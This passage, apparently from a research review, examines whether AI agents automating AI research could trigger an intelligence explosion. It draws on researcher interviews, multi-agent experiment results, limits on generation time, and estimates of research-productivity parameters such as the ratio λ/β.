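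The interviewees disagreed most about whether faster thinkers could make the experiments shorter. One expected a tenfold gain from running them at the smallest useful scale, while another expected 5%. One warned that some methods don't show their value in small models. They also disagreed about how well the copies would work together. One said "maybe it's just really hard to divide up the work between them" and feared that the copies would spend their time reviewing one another's code. Another thought that copies with the same weights might avoid the communication problems of large companies.

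The interviews took place in March 2024. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

Adding agents can help more than giving one agent more time. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, doubling an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours, the same total agent-hours, gained 5.4 points. The small gain from the longer session may reflect a weakness of current agents, since *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* also found that their progress flattened in long sessions. On one task, a team of agents that periodically dropped its old sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs.

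Even very fast researchers would need some time to produce each new generation of AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how a minimum time per generation would limit growth. Suppose each generation doubles the quality of AI, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, infinitely many generations would fit into ten years. With a minimum of three months, the acceleration stops after 14 generations, and quality then grows exponentially, doubling every three months.

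Chan and colleagues report that training runs for today's largest models can take three months or longer. But developers can improve one model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms could progressively shorten both training and experiments. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how much such slow steps would hold back progress.

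### Estimates and guesses

Researchers have estimated the ratio λ/β much better than λ itself. If growth has been steady, the extra researchers must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

λ / β = growth of technology / growth of researchers.

Suppose technology has grown by 30% a year and the number of researchers by 20%, both measured as continuous rates, so that the ratio of the two is 1.5. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.67 fits these rates, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.33. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would become a hundred times as fast under the first pair and only ten times as fast under the second.

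A ratio above 1 is the usual condition for an intelligence explosion once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. These estimates are compatible with both acceleration and slowdown, even without accounting for a ceiling on parallel work.

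Tadepalli also questions what S counts in the standard equation, where enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on GPT. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do at all. As more copies of the same AI are added, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

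The values of λ in these forecasts are mostly assumptions. The 0.4 in the debate about SlowCorp came from one participant's memory of studies of software engineering, a field where people may divide work quite differently. Which of Trammell's three cases applies depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, and nobody has measured that. The agent experiments cover only tasks that last hours or a few days.

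AI companies hold much of the missing data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists three main unknowns: how fast efficiency improves inside the companies, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how much AI contributes to their advances. Those figures would improve estimates of the ratio, but estimating λ and β separately requires a sudden change in the number of researchers. A company could create one by giving randomly chosen projects ten times as many agents but the same computing power for experiments. It could then compare their progress with that of its other projects over the next few weeks.
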